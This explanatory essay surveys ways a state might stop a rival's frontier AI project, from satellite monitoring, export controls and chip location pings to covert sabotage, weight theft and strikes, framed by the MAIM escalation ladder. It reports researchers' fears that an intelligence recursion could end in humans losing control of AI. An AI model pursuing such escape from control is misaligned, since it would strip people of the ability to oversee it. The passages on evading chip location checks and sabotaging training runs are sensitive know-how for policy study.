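# Graduated options for stopping rival AI development, from monitoring to sabotage and strikes

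## What an AI project depends on, and what it means to stop one

A state that fears a rival's work on artificial intelligence can monitor that work, refuse to sell the rival chips, build limits into the chips it does sell, cut off access to rented computing, sabotage the software or bomb the buildings. Governments already use some of these measures against rivals' AI industries, while others appear only in strategy papers. The measures differ in how much force they involve and how long they would delay a rival.

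The target is usually a frontier project, meaning an effort to build AI at least as capable as any yet built. A company, a government, or a company with government backing may run it. How hard the project is to stop depends on its components.

### Training runs, checkpoints and weights

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one part of the network influences another. Anyone with the file and enough chips to run it can use the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards without the developer's permission.

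A training run finds good values for the model's weights, which start out random. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages give the model tasks, such as repairing software, and strengthen whatever led to success. A frontier run takes months on tens of thousands of chips, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. The developers find out in full what the model can do only after the run ends.

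Chips fail constantly in a run of that size, so engineers save copies of the run's state, called checkpoints, at intervals. Suppose a fire destroys a data center in the third month of a run, and the last checkpoint, six hours old, is on a server in another city. The project has lost six hours of training and, far worse, its chips, but it can resume from the checkpoint once it finds others.

### The inputs, and which of them an outsider can reach

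| Input | Can outsiders see it? | Can they cut it off? | Can the project copy it? | Can the project rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Partly, through sales and shipments | Yes, while few firms make them | No | Only by buying or making more |
| Chip factories and their machines | Yes | Yes, by refusing machines, parts and service | Only with years of work | Over years |
| Data centers | Yes, if large | Partly, through chips, power and equipment | Yes, at full cost | In months to a few years |
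| Electricity | Yes | Yes, by damaging plants or lines | No | Yes, with new or on-site generation |
| Staff | Partly | Partly, through visas and job offers | No, though AI now does part of their work | Slowly |
| Algorithms | Rarely | No, once people know them | Yes, almost free | Yes, others can rediscover them |
| Model weights | No | Only by destroying every copy | Yes, perfectly | By repeating the training run |

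Most policy has concentrated on the top rows, which are physical, rather than the bottom rows, which are information. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this is because algorithms and data are intangible, while chips can be counted, tracked and withheld. They also argue that compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is the main determinant of what AI can do. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests, and note that the leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.

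That correlation probably overstates how much a chip shortage limits a project. Newer models have had more compute, but also better algorithms and data, and a simple correlation cannot separate the effects of the three. A shortage slows and weakens a project, but developers can still improve their models in other ways. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) credits China's developers with coming close to the leading American models on much less compute, by improving model designs and making training more efficient.

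Few companies can make chips suitable for frontier models, and much of the production is in Taiwan. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. A country without access to these factories and machines can try to build its own, but that would take many years.

Data centers are hard to hide, and outsiders can learn a lot about them without spies. For *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research group Epoch AI starts from company announcements and news, then studies satellite images and building permits. Where it does not know the number of chips, it infers the site's power from the visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It warns that sites below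 roughly 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together add up to a lot of capacity. Images of a building also do not show what the chips inside are doing. One site may host a training run, a chatbot service and several unrelated customers at once, so an attack on the training run would also hit the others.

AI developers quickly replace and outgrow their computing sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Builders achieved this pace with unrestricted access to chips and equipment, and a project under embargo or attack could not count on matching it.

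Staff are harder to classify. A state can lure a rival's engineers away or deny them visas, but it cannot take back what they know. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that a company that expelled them would send their skills abroad. Researchers can also take algorithmic ideas with them when they leave a laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that any company could keep its secrets from a determined superpower without years of effort that would cripple its own work.

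Weights are the extreme case. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and some developers give theirs away. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines these open weights as trained weights released for anyone to download and run. Once weights are released this way, no later measure can recall them.

It is uncertain how long the physical inputs will remain the weak point. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that rivals can probably see and sabotage one another's projects as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international agreement to stop frontier AI.

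### The state of the race in December 2026

The United States leads in AI. Three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) hold essentially all of the top ten places on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 祁 reports. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Estimates of how far behind Chinese models are in time vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi 93 days behind the first public American model with the same score, while the US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in the spring. Both compare released models, and the laboratories may have had stronger ones in private. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code. It wrote over 90% of code contributions at Anthropic in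 September, according to a company filing described in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and 75% of new code at Google as of April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic and Amazon run the largest operating AI data center, at New Carlisle, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts of power capacity for computing hardware alone. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts, a difference within Epoch AI's margin of error. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

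### Why a state might want to stop a rival

The worry about a rival's lead in AI is that it might end in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A lead of a few months in chatbots would not justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would gain much more than one new weapon, because it could speed up every later military invention. They imagine systems that find missile submarines in the open ocean, or locate every mobile launcher on land, and so remove the rival's ability to strike back. Nobody has built such systems, and nobody knows whether superintelligence would produce them, but a government that waits to find out may be too late to respond.

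The route that most alarms strategists is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous research. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. In theory, 10,000 copies of it would work as fast as a million human researchers. Bottlenecks would remove much of that speed, since experiments still take time and chips. But even an overall tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year, and an initial three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of ordinary progress.

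No laboratory has announced that it has reached this point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls it recursive self-improvement and describes it as neither reached nor inevitable. By November, according to Europa Press, the company was telling investors that it might be about to meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That forecast depended on future models, and humans were still directing development.

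A recursion also raises the other fear, that the rival will build the system and then be unable to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control the likely result of a recursion run at full speed. They argue that present safeguards are only moderately reliable and that nobody can rehearse the later stages without running the risk itself. Barnett and Scher go further and treat loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome of superintelligence built soon. These are expert judgments, not measured probabilities. But who might attack whom depends less on whether the fear is correct than on whether a government with the means to act comes to share it.

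The two fears call for different remedies. A government that fears domination can accept a rival that stays level or falls behind, and will want to continue its own project. A government that fears losing control of AI altogether benefits from a rival's delay only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer, and its own laboratories are part of the danger. The target will notice which fear is behind a demand to stop. If the other side carries on with its own work, the target will see the demand as a bid for advantage, whatever the stated reason.

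### Deter, delay, degrade, halt, roll back

"Stopping" a project can mean several things, and a measure that achieves one of them may be useless for another. Deterring a rival means persuading it not to start, or not to go past a certain point. Delaying a project holds up its progress for a limited time, such as the months it takes to replace a wrecked power transformer. Degrading a project leaves it running but makes it less effective, for instance by tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Halting a project stops its progress for as long as someone keeps the measure up. (Barnett and Scher use "Halt" more narrowly, for a worldwide moratorium by agreement.) Rolling back a project takes away a capability that the rival already has.

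Rolling a project back is by far the hardest, because the attacker would have to find every copy of the weights, and the staff would still remember how they made them. Delaying a project and halting it look the same on the first day. The difference is whether the attacker can keep finding and reaching the project faster than it can rebuild. A single strike that sets a project back a year is a delay, but repeated strikes amount to a halt if the attacker can find each replacement site and hit it before it opens.

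That in turn depends on how determined the rival project is. A determined project is a frontier project whose backers will accept heavy losses and will hide, harden and rebuild it to keep it going. A state program might qualify if its leaders think that losing the race means losing their independence, but a startup whose investors leave when its chips fail to arrive does not. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such leaders could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of the AI. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Leaders willing to take the larger risk are unlikely to stop because of an export ban. Outsiders can only guess in advance how determined a project is, and an attack may well make its backers more determined.

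### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from acting by changing what it expects the consequences to be. Unlike the other aims, deterrence has no visible effect when it succeeds. The rival's chips are intact and its engineers are still working, but it has decided not to go ahead.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. A heavy bicycle lock deters a thief who thinks he can't get through it before somebody comes. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. A driver can park in front of a fire hydrant, but the fine costs more than the parking space is worth.

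A credible threat to ruin an AI training run is deterrence by denial, while a threat of sanctions, or of strikes on something unrelated to AI, is deterrence by punishment. Mutual assured AI malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, relies mainly on denial, with punishment in reserve. A determined project's backers may think success is worth almost any punishment. Denial only has to convince them that they will not succeed, but that requires the threatening state to actually be able to find the project and damage it, more than once if necessary.

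## Ordering the measures by how coercive they are

Strategists often rank the ways of holding back a rival's AI project from mild to severe, so that a government knows where to start and what it has in reserve. Ranking them is difficult because severity has several parts, which do not always increase together.

Strategic theory often uses "coercion" narrowly, to mean making the other side prefer to give way. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), distinguishes this kind of bargaining from seizing or disabling something by sheer strength. In this sense, threatening a missile strike on a data center is coercion because it works only if the owner gives in, but the strike itself is not, because it works whatever the owner wants. For ranking measures, it is more useful to call a measure coercive to the extent that it overrides the target's will, which covers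 both the threat and the strike.

### Six scales

How coercive a measure is depends most obviously on whether the rival **consents** to it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state can learn about a rival's project by espionage or by agreed inspection, and can stop it by sabotage or with an off-switch that both sides control. The information or stoppage may be the same either way, but the rival has accepted only the inspection and the shared switch.

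**Force** concerns whether a measure breaks things or hurts people. Refusing to sell a chip does neither. Malware that makes machinery wreck itself is harder to classify, because it causes physical damage without anyone firing a weapon.

**Reversibility** is how easily a measure can be undone. A government can lift an export ban quickly, although the rival does not regain the months it lost. It cannot undo deaths or the theft of model weights.

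**Deniability** is the attacker's ability to deny responsibility for an act. A victim that cannot prove who did it, or prefers not to say, is under less pressure to retaliate.

**Harm to bystanders** can be large even when the target is narrow, as in an attack on a shared data center.

**Intrusion on sovereignty** depends on whether the measure reaches into territory or systems the target controls. Spyware on a researcher's phone intrudes in this way, but an export ban takes effect at the seller's border.

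Any single ranking of measures by how coercive they are depends on how one weighs considerations such as sovereignty and the number of people harmed. A ban on chip sales uses no force, involves no trespass and can end at any time, but it hurts every university and company in the target country that wanted the chips. Covert sabotage of one training run involves breaking into another country's computers, but it may delay only one laboratory by a few days. Someone who cares most about sovereignty will call the sabotage more coercive, while someone who cares most about the number of people harmed will say the ban is, and no further fact about the two measures would settle the disagreement.

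Writers also disagree about which measures count as coercive. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called threats to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and the threat against it is self-defense. But a measure can be both coercive and justified, as when a police officer handcuffs a burglar.

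### Kahn's ladder

The image of an escalation ladder comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, a physicist who joined RAND in 1947. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, Kahn still wrote in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. Then the United States and the Soviet Union got through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn laid out a ladder of 44 rungs, from a quarrel to the end of the world.

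Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces the rungs with long extracts from Kahn's book. The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which the two sides use the language of crisis without quite meaning it. The highest is "spasm" war, in which they fire everything. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, with a threshold between each. One threshold is the point where nuclear war no longer seems unthinkable, another is the first attack on the enemy's homeland, and the last is the deliberate destruction of cities. He also compared escalation to an elevator in a seven-floor department store, where a leader can choose among several options on the same floor.

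Krepon (2009), in *Herman Kahn*, lists eight factors that Kahn used to judge the degree of escalation, including the damage done, the precedents broken, the provocation, the resolve or recklessness shown and the apparent closeness to all-out war. An act can score high on one factor and low on another, so Kahn had to use judgment to rank acts on a single ladder.

A RAND report on conflict short of war, *Stretching and Exploiting Thresholds for High-Order War*, quotes Kahn's warning that no particular ladder should count as a theory of international relations, and adds that American officials used the ladder to make strategy anyway. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that the ladder is "too neat". Kahn had himself drawn a different one for the Soviet Union, because he reasonably assumed that Moscow would not rank things as Washington did. American war plans nevertheless relied on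 Soviet planners respecting the rungs, and Krepon says it became clear after the Cold War that this was badly mistaken.

### Why conflicts pause at conspicuous lines

Kahn's thresholds have lasted better than his rungs, and Schelling explains them best. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who cannot negotiate, and would not trust each other if they did, can keep a war limited. Each side has to guess where the other will stop. In the Second World War both sides held stocks of poison gas but did not use them on the battlefield. A rule of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" was simple enough that each side could expect the other to settle on it without discussion.

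The same reasoning explains why rivers, coastlines and national borders make good stopping places, and why the United States could convincingly limit its help to the French in Indochina to equipment. Sending no soldiers is a clear limit, but a government that has sent 5,000 cannot easily convince anyone that it will not send 10,000. Schelling concluded that limited conflict takes place in a "lumpy, discrete world", where both sides recognize differences of kind more readily than differences of amount. His own advice sometimes ran into this problem. In 1961 he suggested to President Kennedy that a few nuclear weapons might serve as a signal in a war over Berlin. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon official Paul Nitze objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and the Americans would then use twelve.

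The RAND study *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The amount of damage is a poor guide to whether a conflict has escalated. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused more death and destruction than the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, but the American and Japanese governments both treated Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. American submarines destroyed Japan's merchant shipping, and with it the Japanese economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the war.

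Escalation thresholds are subjective, so one side may see a threshold where the other does not. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles to strike an air-defense site in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. RAND reports that Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced that weapon before in the conflict, saw its use as a major escalation.

In a conflict over AI, the use of physical force is the most conspicuous line. It differs in kind from other measures, it has long been treated as a line, and satellites and news cameras will usually show when someone crosses it. A limit such as "no more than 50,000 chips a year" is a much weaker line, like a rule that allows some poison gas in war instead of none. A government could tighten chip controls in small steps for a decade, as submarines gradually wore down Japan's shipping in the Second World War, and do great damage without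 ever crossing a line that everyone recognizes.

### The MAIM ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in March 2025, proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and includes an escalation ladder for AI. It calls an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". The example ladder has five rungs, divided by four named lines.

Espionage is the least coercive measure. Intelligence agencies read an AI developer's workplace messages, break into employees' phones and study its buildings. They learn how far the project has come and where it is vulnerable.

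Above the "covert sabotage threshold", the attacker does harm while hiding it. Hackers or insiders may degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected, or make chips fail more often. Stealing model weights also belongs at this level.

Above the "overt sabotage threshold", the attacker does obvious damage by deleting code or by using a cyberattack to disable a data center or the power plant that supplies it.

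A state that crosses the "kinetic threshold" hits the same kinds of target with physical force. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary and want states to build up their cyberattack options to avoid them.

The last line marks the "escalation to broader hostilities". Beyond it, the attacker strikes data centers on a large scale or threatens things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that at this point the threat changes from denial to punishment.

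Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to know the steps of escalation in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. MIRI adds that escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down and lets an attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. Covert sabotage serves these purposes poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so sabotage can go unnoticed. But developers who blame a poor result on a bug will look for the bug and try again, unaware that anybody objects to their project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can say who is responsible. A general fear of sabotage may well have that effect, but developers can't take a particular act of sabotage as a warning if they don't notice it.

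The ladder starts with spying, so it leaves out almost everything a state can do openly and peacefully. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses export controls and chips that report their location, but in a separate chapter on keeping AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. That is a large gap for a government worried about a superpower. When MIRI asked in April 2025 why states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, it named export controls as the only exception.

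### A longer list, from monitoring to strikes

Adding the peaceful and agreed measures, and marking each one on the six scales, gives a longer ladder:

| Measure | Target consents? | Physical force? | Reversible? | Deniable? | Harm to bystanders | Reaches into target's territory or systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside (satellites, trade records) | No | No | Nothing to undo | Rarely needs to be | None | No |
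| Agreed inspection | Yes | No | Yes | No | Little | Yes, by invitation |
| Espionage | No | No | No, secrets stay known | Often | Loss of privacy | Yes |
| Refusing chips and chipmaking machines | No | No | Yes, except for lost time | No | Wide: other buyers, and the sellers | No |
| Limits built into chips and disclosed at sale | Yes, as a condition of sale | No | Usually | No | Other users of the chips | Yes, through the chips |
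| Refusing cloud computing and access to models | No | No | Yes, quickly | No | Ordinary customers | No, if the servers are abroad |
| Theft of model weights | No | No | No | Often | Few at first | Yes |
| Covert sabotage of a training run | No | Rarely | Mostly, from checkpoints | Yes | Others using the site | Yes |
| Switching off sold chips without consent | No | No | Yes, if the seller relents | Hardly | Everyone relying on the chips | Yes |
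| Overt cyberattack on a data center or its power | No | Sometimes, in its effects | After repairs | Sometimes | Other customers, perhaps households | Yes |
| Physical attack on data centers, power or chip plants | No | Yes | Only by rebuilding; deaths, never | Rarely | Staff, neighbors, customers | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | No | Usually | Largely not | No | Whole populations | Yes |

The table orders measures mainly by what happens to the project. A rival first only watches it, then withholds things from it, then damages it from within, and finally blows it up. Ranking by violation of sovereignty would make espionage more coercive than the export ban. Ranking by breadth of harm would make the ban much more coercive than covert sabotage, and ranking strictly by consent would put inspection first. Neighboring rows in the middle could reasonably be swapped. For instance, cutting off cloud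 computing comes after refusing chips because it can interrupt work already under way, but it is also easier to reverse.

An agreed measure can have as large an effect as a severe one. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch" for AI, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous development everywhere if governments decide to. It could stop more computing than any air raid. It would be among the least coercive measures for a state that joined freely, but among the most coercive for a state that refused to join and had the halt enforced against it.

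### Hard cases

Stealing a model's weights is espionage in method, since the thief makes a copy and the victim keeps the original. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless count it as covert sabotage, with good reason, because a successful theft can erase the victim's lead overnight if the thief has enough chips to run the model.

Stealing a rival's model does not stop the rival from developing AI. For a government that fears domination, theft may be enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. For a government that fears losing control of AI, theft makes matters worse because two projects could then go wrong. The table puts theft just below sabotage because the victim can carry on working. Theft is still more serious than ordinary spying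 because nobody can take the weights back.

**A remote off-switch.** Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that need regular authorization to keep running, and compare them to an iPhone that its owner can disable after a theft. If a buyer accepts that condition and then smuggles the chips to a forbidden country, switching them off enforces the terms of the sale. But the seller's government might also switch off 100,000 chips during a crisis, even though the buyer has kept every term. This does no physical damage, and the government could restore the chips with a message, but until then the data center is as useless as if it had been bombed. The buyer agreed to the feature but not to this use of it, so the act belongs beside an overt cyberattack, several rows below the limits disclosed at sale.

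On the MAIM ladder, a cyberattack on a power plant falls below the kinetic threshold and a missile attack on the same plant falls above it. States so far have tended to treat the two differently, even when both leave families without heating. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) lists Russia's wintertime attack on Ukraine's electrical grid among the most worrying cyberattacks to that date, but also reports the optimists' observation that none of them had warranted an armed response. That supports ranking cyberattacks below missile attacks, but only for cyberattacks of the size seen so far. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. A cyberattack that cuts power to one data center can reasonably stay below the kinetic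 threshold. One that blacks out a city and leads to patients' deaths belongs with physical attacks, because the victim state will probably judge it by the deaths.

An export ban that costs a rival's companies $50 billion over three years would do far more damage than a drone strike that wrecks a $10 million transformer and injures nobody. The table still puts the strike much higher, for a reason Schelling gave. Both sides can recognize a limit of no force at all, but after a strike on one transformer, it is hard to say why a second should be off limits.

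Kahn's own ladder shows that this is not the only defensible answer. He put a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade on rung 20, eight rungs above large conventional war, because its pressure continues for as long as it lasts. He meant something harsher than a refusal to sell chips, since navies enforce blockades, but his reason applies to both, because each keeps doing harm day after day while a strike is over in minutes. A government under a tightening chip embargo could decide that it is already under attack, even if the seller believes it is still on a low rung.

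## Watching a rival's chips and data centers

Monitoring means gathering information about a rival's AI project without interfering with it. It is the mildest measure, and the others depend on it. A state cannot sabotage a data center it has not found, or judge whether an export ban is working without some idea of how many chips the rival has. It needs to know where the chips are, how much compute each site has and what the rival is doing with that compute. Trade records and satellite images reveal a lot about location and size but very little about how the compute is used, which is the hardest to learn and often matters most.

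### Finding chips and measuring sites

An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale or shipment can leave a record. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace how restricted chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, probably reach China. Universities acquired some of the chips, and others traveled through Southeast Asia. The corporate data showed the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. Kondi did this work for C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, so a government with customs powers and spies can presumably learn more.

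Smuggled chips are often hard to trace past the shell company that imported them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, says that a company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. American authorities have tried to follow suspicious shipments by hiding tracking devices in them, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a tracker is useful only until somebody finds it or separates it from the chips.

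The size of a site is easier to estimate. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so Epoch AI can infer a site's power from its cooling equipment. But new chips do far more work per watt than old ones, so an analyst who knows a building's power supply but not its chips could badly misjudge its computing capacity. Purchase records or a source inside the company can reveal which chips it uses.

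### What a hidden data center has to hide

A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centers, and Epoch AI warns that sites below roughly 100 megawatts are harder to find. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, a 100-megawatt site can run about 50,000 chips. That is within the "tens of thousands" that Hendrycks and colleagues gave in 2025 for a frontier training run, although the largest known site now has about ten times as much power.

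Several small sites could also work together. Linking them for a single training run would slow it somewhat, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The later stages of training, in which copies of the model attempt tasks separately, are easier to spread out. A project could also put its chips inside an existing industrial site, such as an aluminum smelter, where a large power line would not look unusual. Building underground would hide the data center itself, but it would still have to release its heat, and crews, transformers and power lines are hard to conceal during construction.

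An analyst can also look for missing chips. Suppose trade records suggest that a country has 500,000 advanced chips, and its known data centers appear to hold 350,000. The other 150,000 may be in storage, in ordinary small server rooms or in a secret facility. This method is crude. If the estimate for the known sites were off by a factor of 1.4, the margin Epoch AI allows for single sites, they could hold anywhere from 250,000 to 490,000 chips, and at the upper end only 10,000 would be missing. Errors across many sites partly cancel out, unless the analyst has made the same mistake about all of them.

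A secret project is therefore more likely to escape notice if it is small or if it uses chips that no outsider counted, such as smuggled chips or chips from the rival's own factories.

### What the chips are doing

An outsider who knew the location of every data center a rival had would still not know whether the chips were training a new model, serving the public or running AI agents that do research. Electricity use offers a hint. A large training run tends to draw power around the clock, with sudden dips when many chips pause together, while the power used to serve a chatbot rises and falls with demand over the day. An outsider would need the utility's data or access to the site's systems to see these patterns, and the operator could disguise them by running other work at the same time.

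An intelligence recursion, the activity that most worries strategists, may also look the most ordinary. A large share of the chips would be running existing models as researchers, which from outside looks much like running them for customers. An observer would have to read the laboratory's messages, recruit one of its staff or inspect its records to tell the two apart.

Agreed inspections could reveal more than satellites can. Inspectors could count the chips, compare them with purchase records and check the operator's logs of what ran on them. But the host would have to let a rival's experts near its most valuable secrets, and the inspectors could visit only the sites they knew about.

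### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also help confirm its own location after sale, a process called location verification. The most developed method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a signal.

Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought a chip and an American regulator wants to check that the chip is still there. A trusted computer in Singapore, known as a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, then sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and records how long the exchange took.

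Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The general rule is

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round trip in ms ÷ 2).

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back over fiber, even with a perfectly straight cable and no processing time. A chip that replies to Singapore in 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen.

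The method is hard to cheat because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Radio and laser signals travel about 300 kilometers per millisecond, faster than signals in fiber, and could in theory bring a reply from Shenzhen in a little over 17 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would use this higher speed in the calculation. That would put the chip that replied in 10 milliseconds within 1,500 kilometers, which still excludes Shenzhen.

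A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away, if the connection is poor. A chip in Shenzhen could take just as long. The landmark servers therefore have to be fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be, especially near a border. Using several servers can narrow down the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

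Transformer notes that satellite navigation is more precise than timing, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data center walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timing is harder to falsify and still precise enough to help enforce export controls. Timing would also be cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that it would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and that the necessary update to the chips' software might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, which suggests that regulators might not need to build many of their own.

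This method depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it from a chip in China could put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would then answer in the chip's place. More simply, a smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet. If the chip stopped responding, investigators would have a reason to visit the buyer, but the chip might be long gone by then. A ping also can't disable a chip. That would require an off-switch, which is a separate and much more intrusive feature.

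### How CSET compared the methods

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have made the broadest comparison of ways to locate exported chips. In October 2026, Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, about their study. He and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed five families of methods:

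- physical inspections, in which someone goes to the site
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and pings

The CSET researchers said an acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

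The CSET researchers compared the two qualifying methods, pings and physical inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a strong result for pings on cost, since it evidently does not depend on one favorable set of assumptions. But pings would not necessarily find most smuggled chips, and the researchers still want physical inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up suspicious cases.

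Feldgoise expects pings to produce leads for investigators and to make smuggling more expensive. He thinks the extra cost could deter some smugglers, but calls the size of that effect unknowable. One reason is that nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected now. One estimate is that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but any such figure is extrapolated from the schemes that investigators happened to discover.

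CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to an error of about a third of a millisecond in a signal's round trip through fiber. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not one data center from its neighbor. Pings also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would pass every location check. Voltgrid News, relaying a Tech Times article, adds that a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

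Pings cover only chips whose seller has set up the system, which is their biggest limitation for a government worried about a frontier project. Washington could use them to notice when American chips are diverted, but it would learn nothing about Chinese-made chips in a Chinese data center. Pings would be even less useful to Beijing, because American companies keep many of their chips in the United States and China has no say in how they are built. China would have to rely on satellite images, published information and spies.

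### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to require some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require advanced chips to have "security mechanisms" before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Companies would have 180 days after enactment to comply.

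The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require mechanisms that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce chooses the mechanisms, such as pings or periodic on-site audits. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a buyer could move the evidence before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

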